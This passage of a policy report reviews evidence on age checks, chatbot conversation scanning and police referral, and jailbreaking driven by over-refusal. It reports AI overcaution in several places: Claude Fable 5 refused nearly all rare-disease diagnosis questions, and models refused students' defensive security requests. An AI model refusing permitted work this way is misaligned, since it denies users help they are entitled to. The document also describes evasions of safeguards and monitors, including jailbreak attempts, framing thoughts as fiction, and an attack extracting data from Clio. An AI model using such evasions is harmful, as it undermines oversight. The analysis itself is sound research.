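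Searches for XVideos rose, but not enough to offset the fall in searches for Pornhub, which had started with about three times as many. On these figures, searches for the two sites together fell by roughly a quarter. An earlier version of the paper, Lang, Listyg and colleagues' *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), reports that the results held up under most of 3,200 alternative estimates, although the VPN result was the least consistent.

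But searches are an imperfect measure of how many people visit a site or use a VPN. A regular visitor may type in a site's address, and someone who searches for Pornhub may find only a notice that it is blocked. A person who searches for a VPN may never install one, or may install it once and use it for years. Lang and colleagues found that worldwide searches for each site closely followed its traffic, but the laws may have weakened that link in the states that passed them. Google also judges location by internet address, so it may count a Texan using a VPN as a searcher somewhere else. The data don't include ages, so they can't be used to determine whether the laws kept any children out.

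Louisiana provides a rough test of whether a less intrusive check would have prevented the shift. Its system told a site only that a visitor was over 18, and could plausibly keep the visitor anonymous. Lang and colleagues found that searches for Pornhub still fell about as much there as in the other states, where most people could not get in. The increase in VPN searches was smaller in Louisiana and faded quickly. This is only one state, and some residents may not have understood or trusted the system. *Online age verification is not the same as flashing your ID*, by the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which campaigns against these laws, describes a temporary resident who could not get in because she had no Louisiana ID.

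Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided several of these problems by measuring browsing itself. They used records from about 550,000 Americans who had agreed to install tracking software, which also recorded visits through a VPN. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites before the restrictions:

- about 50 were on sites that never restricted access;
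- 30 continued on restricted sites, mainly through VPNs;
- 10 moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones;
- 10 stopped.

People therefore got around the restrictions for about four-fifths of the browsing time that the restrictions covered. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25, which is some evidence against the fear that age checks drive people to the worst parts of the internet. But the tracking software missed private browsing, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, while most people watch pornography on their phones.

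The panel also included only adults. Those aged 18 to 24 cut back their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more. This suggests that teenagers might also evade the restrictions easily. But viewing fell more on computers in homes with children than in other homes, and Brown and colleagues consider the evidence on minors inconclusive.

The study measures what happens when a popular site blocks users more than what happens when it asks them for identification, because most Pornhub users in these states had no way to prove their age to the site.

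### Which checks people refuse

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of intrusion more directly in *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*. They recruited 1,635 adults for what appeared to be a study of R-rated film clips, then told them to prove their age through an outside company called AgeGuardian. The researchers had invented the company, and no documents or images left the participants' devices. Each person got one kind of check, chosen at random.

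| Check | What the participant had to provide | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tick box | A statement of age | 99% |
| Email lookup | An email address | 86% |
| Face scan | An image of their face | 51% |
| Identity document | A photo of a government ID | 23–27% |
| Identity document with liveness check | A photo of the ID and proof of a live person | 18% |

The range for identity documents covers three versions. One included no reassurance, another included a promise to use the data only for checking age, and the third added a promise to delete identifying information afterwards. The promises made no statistically significant difference.

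Privacy concerns may not explain all these differences. Finding a passport takes more effort than typing an email address, and some participants may not have had one nearby. An email address can also identify someone, yet most participants gave theirs, perhaps because they were used to entering it on websites.

Refusing a check is also different from bypassing it. Participants who refused missed some film clips, and the experiment did not measure whether they would have gone to another site. Refusal may be even more common on a real adult site, where visitors can easily go elsewhere. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation reports that fewer than 5% of visitors to one platform, JustForFans, were willing to complete its check. Some of the rest may have been minors, whom the check was meant to stop.

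### Britain after July 2025

Since July 2025, British law has required sites that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age checks. Ofcom, which enforces the law, found in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) that 32 services completed over 69 million checks in the second half of 2025. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had age checks and another 10 blocked British users. Estimated daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third, although some people may have kept visiting through VPNs.

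VPN use rose sharply when the rules began and stayed high, at an estimated 2.2 million daily users compared with 1.2 million before. Ofcom's traffic data can't distinguish adults from children, but in its surveys a quarter of children aged 11 to 17 said they had used a VPN in the previous six months, and only 5% of all the children surveyed said they had used one to reach age-restricted content or features. Britain has about five and a half million children of that age, so 5% would be around 275,000. Even if all of them were new users who connected every day, they would account for little more than a quarter of the increase. Ofcom warns that children may have under-reported their evasion, but most of the extra users were probably adults.

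In a survey of pornography users aged 16 and over, 96% of current users who had ways around age checks cited concerns about personal data. In separate interviews, almost all participants supported stricter checks in principle, but one said, "there's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website". Americans similarly support the aim but doubt the method. *Americans want kids shielded from the internet* (Gioino, 2026) reports that most adults do not trust age-verification laws to work.

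Ofcom also tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8% visited a pornography site. Half of these children went only to sites with age checks, and the other half, 4% of the panel, most likely saw pornography on a site without age checks. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted under 30 seconds, which suggests that many children reached an age check and left.

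Five children visited pornography sites both in this study and in an earlier one, done before the checks began. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight. But one 14-year-old boy, who had visited only Pornhub in the earlier study, visited 25 pornography sites this time. The checks seem to have worked on the sites that used them, but a determined child could look elsewhere. Sites without checks would have been easy to find, since in May 2026 a third of Google's first-page results for general pornography searches led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British users.

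Adults who avoid checks by moving to unchecked sites can indirectly harm children, because they bring those sites advertising income and make them more prominent. Ofcom found that 10 of 17 unchecked sites it examined had gained traffic, with one growing from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000. Since January 2026, the number of sites with checks among the 100 most popular has been falling as unchecked sites rise into that group.

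Enforcement can reduce this displacement without making the checks milder. After Ofcom investigated the providers of 88 adult services, 73% of those services added checks or blocked British users. But Ofcom estimates that people in the UK visit around 20,000 pornography services. Researchers at Georgia Tech also found low compliance among self-described adult sites in the US, though their software may have missed some checks.

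Age checks show less sign of a benefit on social media, where they restrict only part of the service. The share of 11- to 17-year-olds who recalled seeing harmful content in the past four weeks was 70% before the rules and 73% several months after. Either poor moderation or poor age checks could explain this.

### How chatbots estimate age

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account's owner was under 18. The system considers the topics a user discusses, when and how often they use ChatGPT, and the account's age, according to IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026). Users it classes as minors get a version that limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role-play, and content promoting unhealthy dieting or extreme beauty standards. The system may class someone as a minor even if they gave an adult's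 date of birth.

An adult who is mistakenly given the teenage version of ChatGPT can ask to verify their age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that an outside company, Persona, may require a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Users who do not verify can generally keep using ChatGPT with the restrictions on, so the system is much milder than one that denies them access.

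Most adults never have to prove their age under this system, but even a fairly accurate one will misclassify many people. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and that the system detects 80 of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would then restrict 45 adults, more than a third of everyone it restricts. If those adults behaved like the participants in Lin and colleagues' experiment, about half would refuse a face scan and about three-quarters would refuse to show an ID.

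The system can also miss minors. Ofcom compared its own estimates of the number of children on four social media services with the number each service identified through age prediction. In some cases, the services' figures were consistently lower. People who browse without logging in may account for part of the gap, but Ofcom has told services to replace or supplement age prediction unless they can demonstrate that it works. The comparison did not include ChatGPT, whose error rates may be higher or lower.

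Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, took a stricter approach, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. Other checks concern identity more than age. 新智元's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* (2026) reports that since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify a physical ID before using its advanced models through its developer service, to prevent unsafe use. It also reports that Anthropic announced identity checks for Claude in June 2026. Some commenters responded that they might as well switch to models running on their own computers, which need not have any checks. Those comments are evidence of annoyance, but not of how many people left.

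Children have found ways to fool age checks. Ofcom's evidence includes reports of fake driving licences and of face scans on Reddit and Discord that accepted a video game character. A trade association for age-checking companies told Ofcom that such tricks typically work only where a service has weakened its safeguards. Liveness detection can't prevent a parent or older sibling from completing the check for a child. In one survey, 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get around strong age checks, and 5% said they had done so in the past year.

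### The Discord breach

In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed a security breach at an outside customer-service company that may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The company had been using the photos to review appeals about age, so some of the victims may have been adults trying to correct a mistake. ChatGPT's age appeals also involve sending a selfie or ID to an outside company, Persona, but it is supposed to delete the documents and share only the user's age information with OpenAI.

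Companies handle age-check data in different ways, so the breach does not prove that every check is dangerous. Two social media services told Ofcom that they processed personal data for the check only on the user's device. One pornography site said its face-scanning provider kept images and identity documents for up to an hour, while a social media service allowed up to 30 days. But users can't easily verify such promises, and the breach gives them a good reason to doubt them. This may be why the reassurances in the experiment by Lin and colleagues had so little effect.

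### Proving age and nothing else

In principle, a person can prove that they are over 18 without revealing who they are. A trusted body, such as a government or bank, checks their identity once and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. When a site requires proof of age, the phone confirms only that its owner is over 18, and the site checks the signature. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, can prevent the trusted body and the site from identifying the visitor even if they work together.

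The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that more private methods are becoming more widely available, but few people seem to use reusable proofs yet. Of the 19 pornography services that Ofcom examined, 12 accepted digital identity services, some of which let people reuse one check on several sites. Digital identity services accounted for only 2% of completed checks. One provider dropped the option after a week because the process was long and users abandoned it. These services vary in how much they reveal about users, so the low figure does not measure demand for the most private designs.

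Together with Louisiana's experience, this suggests that better privacy will not win people over unless the proof is also quick and they believe it works. Lin and colleagues tested promises about data, not a system that made misuse technically impossible. They suggest testing credentials stored on a device next.

EPPC (2025), a US think tank that supports age checks, wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to build proof of age into phones and computers, which would send sites a signal that the user is an adult or a minor. Adults would then avoid repeated checks. Brown and colleagues point out that VPNs would also be less useful for evasion, since the signal would come from the device wherever the user appeared to be. Sites that don't comply with the law could still ignore the signal.

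An age check that some children can evade may still be worth having if it stops those who come across pornography by accident or give up easily, and Ofcom's tracking suggests that many visits are short and unsuccessful. The case for checks weakens if governments try to block every way around them. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that governments may be tempted to ban VPNs, anonymous browsing tools or open-source software that lacks an age check. Companies commonly use VPNs to connect employees to their systems, so a ban would take a security tool away from people who weren't trying to evade an age check.

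## Scanning and human review of chatbot conversations

An age check happens before a conversation, but once the conversation starts, the company that runs the chatbot can also monitor what the user types, including things they have told nobody else. Monitoring can reveal a planned attack or a suicidal crisis in time for someone to act. But people who dislike it can leave, as many of Pornhub's visitors did, or keep using the chatbot and withhold whatever they don't want a stranger to read. What they withhold may be the information the monitoring was meant to find.

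### How a provider monitors chats

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software scans ChatGPT conversations and account behaviour for signs of danger. It includes classifiers, which sort messages into categories, and tools that compare content with lists of known illegal material. When the software flags something, trained staff read the conversation and look at the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case to investigators. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. If a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

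Staff have to read flagged chats because even very accurate software makes many mistakes when it scans hundreds of millions of users. More than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If 1,000 of them were planning serious violence, and the software flagged 90% of those people and one in 10,000 of everyone else, it would flag 900 dangerous users and about 90,000 harmless ones. The number of plotters and the accuracy rates are invented, but whenever real plots are this rare, most people flagged for human review will have done nothing wrong.

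Very few cases reach the police. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not break these down by country or say how many led to arrests. Based on the weekly user figure for early 2026, 200 referrals would be about one for every 4.5 million users. Reports of child sexual exploitation are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, governments made 146 requests for user content, 620 for other account information and 28 emergency requests.

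### The account OpenAI banned before a mass shooting

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* stated that the company might refer a user to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The company did not refer users at risk of harming themselves, citing the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". One argument for this distinction is that the potential victims of an attack have no say in whether the attacker's privacy is worth the risk. Another is that a suicidal person who fears a police visit may stop talking to anyone.

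Two months earlier, in a case involving threats to others, OpenAI's software had flagged the account of a user in Canada. Staff reviewed the account and banned the user, but did not contact the police because they did not find credible and imminent planning. In February 2026, the user killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). DW quotes an apology from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for not alerting law enforcement.

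This is the strongest documented case for monitoring, because both the software and the reviewers flagged a dangerous person eight months before the attack. It is weaker evidence that a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have needed grounds to act on chats that contained no imminent plan, and their intervention would have had to still have an effect many months later.

The ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT either. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had discovered a second account after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary does not say when the user opened that account or what it contained. If the user opened it after the ban, they had replaced an account OpenAI was watching with one it had not connected to them.

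O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria several months before the letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. Users no longer had to mention a target, a means and a time before OpenAI would treat a threat as imminent. Under the new rules, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. It also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds in its scanning software.

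OpenAI's public wording also became firmer. In August 2025, it said it "may" refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. In April 2026, it wrote that it notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Neither statement provides for police referral over self-harm. In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat if the user seemed fixated on violence. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI may also pause an account after several such chats.

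Rijo describes a case in Brazil that OpenAI cited as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. A 36-year-old farmer was accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody, and the conditions of his release included an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son.

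The referral may have saved the boy's life, but nobody can know what the man would have done without it. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's side of the conversation. ChatGPT's replies could be important, for example if they showed that the man and ChatGPT were writing a story.

Failures to refer a user to the police are also much easier to notice than unnecessary referrals. After an attack, journalists and investigators look for missed warnings, but someone who had a pointless police visit has good reason to keep quiet about it. Companies are therefore likely to face more pressure to lower their thresholds for referral than to raise them.

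### Trusted contacts

In May 2026, OpenAI began to offer another response to the risk of suicide. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult user can nominate another adult, such as a friend or relative, for the company to alert in a crisis. It works as follows:

1. The user names one person, who has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If the software detects a serious concern about suicide, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
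3. Trained staff review the chat, and aim to do so within an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that suicide came up in a worrying way, with advice on how to help.

The contact never sees the chat, and the user can change or remove the contact at any time. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says the company will not send the conversation for this review without telling the user.

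The user here chooses who gets the alert and is told before it is sent, unlike the QuietCare residents who did not want alerts to go to their children. A warning in the middle of a crisis could still make someone stop typing.

The feature doesn't help people who never set it up. Someone who is isolated, or whose family is part of the problem, may have nobody to nominate. The feature also works only if the user writes about suicide plainly enough for the software to detect it.

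### What users do when they know

Al-Sibai, of the news site Futurism, reported that people were incensed to learn in August 2025 that OpenAI scanned chats and might call the police. Their anger does not show that they changed their behaviour, because people can complain publicly about ChatGPT and keep using it.

There is little direct evidence on how police referral affects what people type. The most relevant studies are interviews about privacy in general, which find that many people withhold some information but few do much else to protect their privacy.

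Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental health support. Ten withheld or disguised personal details. The other 11 took no precautions, because they trusted the company, thought precautions were futile or hoped their data would help others. Seven of these 11 recognised possible harm but cared more about immediate relief. None of the 21 wanted to stop using their chatbot.

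Disguising details does not necessarily reduce protection. Users who did so said they felt far more comfortable sharing their feelings, and they might otherwise have disclosed less. But one woman asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a 65-year-old character in a book. If she described suicidal thoughts that way, both the software and a human reviewer could easily treat them as fiction. She would have kept using the chatbot while hiding those thoughts from its safeguards, much as one QuietCare resident hid a fall from the sensors.

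Those interviews took place in 2024, a year before OpenAI's statement about the police. Many participants also assumed that medical privacy law covered their chats. The interviewees were not reacting to a known risk of referral to the police, and might have behaved differently if they had understood it.

People hold back more when they can imagine a specific legal consequence. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Most felt comfortable or neutral about doing so, but many avoided asking about abortion. Six of the nine participants in states that ban it cited legal risk as their main reason. Four of the nine in other states would not ask about it either, some because they feared legal consequences and others because they preferred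 more reliable sources.

Fifteen of the 18 had withheld information from a chatbot. One wanted to ask about miscarriage but decided not to. Another made a separate account, connected through a VPN and opened a private browser window to ask about period cramps. Fourteen said they had deleted chats or would do so in future, but only six had done it, some just to tidy up. Most doubted that deletion would work, because they expected the company to keep a copy.

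These women feared that prosecutors would obtain their chats, or that the system would flag certain words along with their location. They were not trying to avoid a safeguard against violence. But users can't see which conversations a company flags or which records a court can demand, so a scanner built to find violent plots may discourage them from asking about miscarriage even if it would never flag the question.

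Temporary chats, which don't stay in the user's history, seem to be less common than withholding information. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a small study of students, three mentioned using temporary chats before the study began and two mentioned deleting their histories. Almost all the participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy in such conversations. A few used only text because they thought they would accidentally reveal more when speaking.

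Some users may not know that anyone could read their chats. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the chat, an employee reviewed it, and the company informed the police, who arrested her. According to the sheriff, she said she had used Claude like a diary. Monitoring probably catches more people while few know about it, so early results may overstate how well it will work once such arrests are widely known.

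Switching to a model that runs on the user's own computer is the hardest response to measure, because the user leaves no further chats with the old provider and may never create any with a new one. If the user switches completely, no company can flag a threat, ban the user or alert a trusted contact. Running a model locally also requires suitable hardware and some technical skill, so careful plotters and privacy enthusiasts are more likely to switch than most people in distress.

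### Evidence from Wikipedia and psychotherapy

Two older studies come closer to showing what fear of surveillance does. Neither involved chatbots.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined how often people read 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views of these articles, which had been rising, then fell abruptly by about a fifth or more and continued to decline. Penney did not find the same pattern in comparison groups of other articles.

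Penney measured people's behaviour rather than their accounts of it, which is an advantage over the chatbot interviews. The main weakness is that other news could have affected interest in terrorism at about the same time. The data also don't show who stopped reading, but most readers of an encyclopaedia article about al-Qaeda are presumably curious or studying, so the drop was mainly in legitimate reading.

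The finding suggests that people may also avoid asking a chatbot about sensitive subjects if they think the authorities are watching, though the size of the effect could be quite different. The Snowden revelations were front-page news around the world for months, whereas many ChatGPT users may never have heard of OpenAI's referral policy. But a chat reveals much more about a person than a page view does, so users who know about the policy have more reason to be careful.

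Therapy is the better comparison for suicidal thoughts. In *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"* (2020), Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber asked 66 patients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. About 70% feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being sent to hospital against their will. Shame and embarrassment were less common reasons. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled.

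Everyone in this sample had concealed something, so the study can't show how many patients do. It does show that a response meant to protect people can keep them from asking for help. Fleming and Brayne's participant likewise wouldn't press her alarm pendant after a fall because she was afraid of going into hospital.

A therapist can sometimes have a patient committed, while OpenAI does not refer self-harm cases to the police. Users who understand that policy have less to fear from ChatGPT than from a therapist. But users who have only read headlines about chatbots and the police may not know that OpenAI treats suicide differently from threats to others, and could hide suicidal thoughts for fear of being reported to the police.

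In the simple model of net protection, suppose that helplines and trusted contacts get help to 30% of suicidal users who disclose their thoughts, and that police referral would raise this to 40%. Referral would then help more people only if it led fewer than a quarter of those users to keep quiet. If the people most afraid of the police were also at the highest risk, even a smaller loss of disclosures would cancel the benefit. Nobody has measured these quantities, but Blanchard and Farber's results give good reason to think the loss would not be trivial.

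### Monitoring patterns instead of people

A provider can learn a lot about how people use a chatbot without having staff read their conversations. Anthropic's system for this is called Clio, which *Clio* (2024) introduced. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper on its weaknesses, outlines the main stages:

1. An AI model reads each chat and writes a short description of some aspect of it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions are to leave out names and other identifying details.
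2. Software groups similar descriptions together, and each group gets a summary.
3. The system discards groups that contain too few chats or users. The cut-off might be 50 chats.
4. Another model checks each summary for personal information and scores it from 1, for direct identifiers such as names, to 5, for only general details.

Suppose several thousand teenagers ask a chatbot how to hide self-injury from their parents. An analyst could see the pattern in a summary and improve the chatbot's answers without learning who any of the teenagers were.

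The same design prevents the system from finding a lone attacker. One person's plan can't form a group of 50, so the system would discard it or merge it into a larger one, perhaps about violent fiction. Even if the plan appeared in a summary, the analyst would not know whom to contact. Clio can replace human reading for understanding users in general, but it could not have identified the Tumbler Ridge account.

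Clio's privacy protections can also fail. *Clio* acknowledges that personal details could survive if several stages miss them in the same way, and that a summary could expose something sensitive about a whole community. *CLIOPATRA* presents an attack that extracts private information from the system's output. Because a model still reads every chat, Clio won't satisfy people who object to any scanning.

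A system like this could help measure the effects of police referral. A provider could compare the share of chats about suicidal thoughts before and after a new policy announcement or a widely reported arrest. A drop would not prove that people were hiding their thoughts, since the mix of users might have changed, but it would be better evidence than angry comments or a few dozen interviews.

### Triggers, thresholds and the law

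The provider can instead keep looking for individuals but limit what it looks for. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) suggests that any monitoring the US government requires could be restricted to predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Companies would delete the data after a set period unless a warrant required them to keep it. The police could not use it to pursue lesser offences, and an independent board would check that the monitoring did not expand.

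Under such rules, a woman asking about abortion could be more confident that the scanner was not meant to flag her. But the rules might also exclude the conversations of someone planning to shoot people in a small town. Since 2025, OpenAI has instead broadened its criteria, letting reviewers act even when a user has not described a specific plan. Broader criteria can catch more such cases, but they also make it harder for ordinary users to predict what will be flagged.

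Publishing the threshold for reporting users would make reporting more predictable. OpenAI has described its criteria in general terms and plans to issue a safety report every six months from early 2027. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to including the number of referrals by country or the number of bans. Brinsa, a consultant, writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that Anthropic reported two users to the police within six weeks without a published threshold. One had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive.

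Publishing a detailed threshold could help a plotter stay just below it, as the Tesla drivers in the IIHS study learned how long they could ignore a warning. Companies could avoid much of that risk by publishing what they don't report. For example, a clear statement that nobody will call the police about suicidal thoughts wouldn't help an attacker. Companies could also safely publish how many referrals turned out to be mistaken, which would help outsiders judge whether the threshold is too low.

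None of this would ease the fear of prosecutors among the women Kaleva and colleagues interviewed, because a court can demand a chat that no scanner has flagged. Addressing that fear requires limits on who can get the records. US law restricts companies' access to users' communications but makes exceptions, including for consent. It also allows a company to tell the police about an immediate danger of death or serious injury, as de Mello Barreto explains, but does not clearly require this. Disclosures under OpenAI's looser criteria may be harder to fit within the emergency exception when a user has not mentioned timing. OpenAI might rely on consent instead, but lawyers often question whether accepting a privacy policy is enough.

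Constitutional protection for chatbot conversations is also unsettled. Under an older US doctrine, people generally lose the expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company, such as a bank. In 2018, the Supreme Court held that location records from mobile phones deserved more protection, partly because they reveal so much about a person's life. De Mello Barreto argues that chats can be even more revealing, but that the case for protecting them is weaker in one respect, because users choose what to type while a phone records its location automatically.

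US providers must report child sexual abuse material when they find it, but they don't have to search for it. De Mello Barreto warns that a similar rule requiring AI companies to report threats might lead some not to look for them, or to adopt encrypted systems and models that run on the user's device, where the companies can't see anything to report. Those companies would then have removed the safeguard themselves, including for users who had never objected to it.

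## Jailbreaking chatbots to meet a legitimate need

Scanning usually lets a conversation continue, but a refusal stops it. Chatbot companies train their models to refuse some requests, and some companies also run filters that block a request before the model can answer. Jailbreaking means getting a model to answer a request that its maker has trained or instructed it to refuse. Some people do this because they want to hurt someone, while others have a harmless question that resembles a dangerous one. Researchers call the refusal of such harmless questions over-refusal. A person who jailbreaks a model to get around over-refusal may get a useful answer but lose other protections, including some they never objected to.

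### Who tries to get past a refusal

For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 UK adults who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024. Chatbots had refused requests from 351 of them, and 231 had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. Those 231 were 28% of the people who answered the question and about two-thirds of those who had met a refusal.

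The survey defined jailbreaking very broadly, as any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limits. Someone who once reworded an innocent question counts the same as someone who spent a weekend trying to defeat every safeguard. The survey measured attempts, so it doesn't show how many succeeded.

Participants could give more than one motive for trying to jailbreak a chatbot. Of the whole sample, 14.2% had wanted to explore the chatbot's abilities and limits, 13.4% had done it for entertainment, and 13.2% had wanted specific information. Women made up 42% of the sample but only 26% of those who had tried. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about chatbots were more likely to have tried.

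About half of those who tried were therefore looking for information, but they didn't necessarily have a legitimate need. Someone seeking information may want to know a medicine's side effects or a former partner's new address. The figure also leaves out some people with good reasons. One participant was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misread an innocent request. Fewer unnecessary refusals would probably help these two and some of the information seekers, but some limits would remain for people who test them for fun.

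### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers usually test for over-refusal by giving a model harmless requests that sound dangerous and counting how many it declines. One well-known set, XSTest, has 250 requests, including "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" Another, OR-Bench, has 80,000. *CLINIC* (2025) creates a medical version by having a model write safe clinical questions built around alarming words, such as questions about drugs that kill cancer cells or opioid use in palliative care.

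A low score on an over-refusal test is not enough to show that a model refuses the right requests, because a model that never refuses anything would get a perfect score. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites OR-Bench's finding that models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a correlation of 0.89 across 32 models. Some of what looks like better safety may therefore be a general tendency to refuse.

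Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *RefusalBench*, using 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions. The task stayed the same across versions, but the protein came from a human, from a serious pathogen, or from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls. In May 2026, 19 models received the same set of requests, and their refusal rates ranged from almost zero to about 95%.

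For each model, the researchers subtracted the share of harmless requests it refused from the share of the riskiest ones it refused. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and one that refuses all of the riskiest requests and no harmless ones scores 1. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and handled the riskiest requests no better.

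This score still counts refusing the riskiest requests as correct, even though those requests described legitimate research, and a scientist developing a treatment for a toxin would disagree. The researchers all work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had run into unexpected refusals in their own work. This gave them a reason to study the problem, but also an interest in looser limits.

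### Refusals in medicine

The most extreme recent example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but thought the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. When the filter blocked a question, the system was supposed to pass it to a less capable Claude model, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

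In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in July by giving the same questions to Fable 5, two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Questions | Refused by Fable 5 | Refused by each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 17.4% | 0.0–0.4% |
| Findings of medical research papers | 20.0% | 0.0% |
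| Specialist board exams | 12.4% | 0.0–0.3% |
| Diagnosis of rare diseases | 99.4% | 0.0% |

The refused questions were not especially difficult. Of the 258 licensing questions that Fable 5 did not answer correctly, the other three models all got 215 right. Most of its refusals on that exam involved basic science rather than patient care. In the rare-disease test, it refused nearly every case from a collection of inherited metabolic disorders, many of which affect young children, but answered more often about autoimmune diseases in adults. Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the 1,115 refused rare-disease questions more neutrally, and Fable 5 still refused 91% of them.

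The study used the developer interface, where refused questions never reached the older model. A doctor using a tool built the same way would have received no answer, although one of the other three models would have given one. The prompts were exam questions and case descriptions, so the study can't show whether any patient was harmed.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filter and retrained it, which cut fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. By then, the filter had become a running joke among users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one who said the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Some users also reported that sessions stopped mid-task.

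Most models rarely refuse ordinary health questions. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental health conversations, and only Claude Opus 5 (1.6% of conversations) and Fable 5 (0.5%) refused any. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Google on medical questions in nine languages. No model explicitly refused more than 0.44% of the questions overall, though GPT-4o refused 2% of those in Zulu. *HealMed* counted a response as a refusal only if it gave no useful information, so it could have missed vague or evasive answers.

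Over-refusal in medicine is therefore concentrated in particular models, subjects and periods. This makes it easy to switch chatbots, because someone refused by one can usually get an answer from another that also has safeguards. Most people who switch probably don't think of it as a bypass.

### Security, fiction and harm reduction

People who defend computer networks have to ask about attacks. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting deliberately vague help as refusal. The rate was 43.8% for requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% for requests about analysing malicious software. The models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" 2.7 times as often as others.

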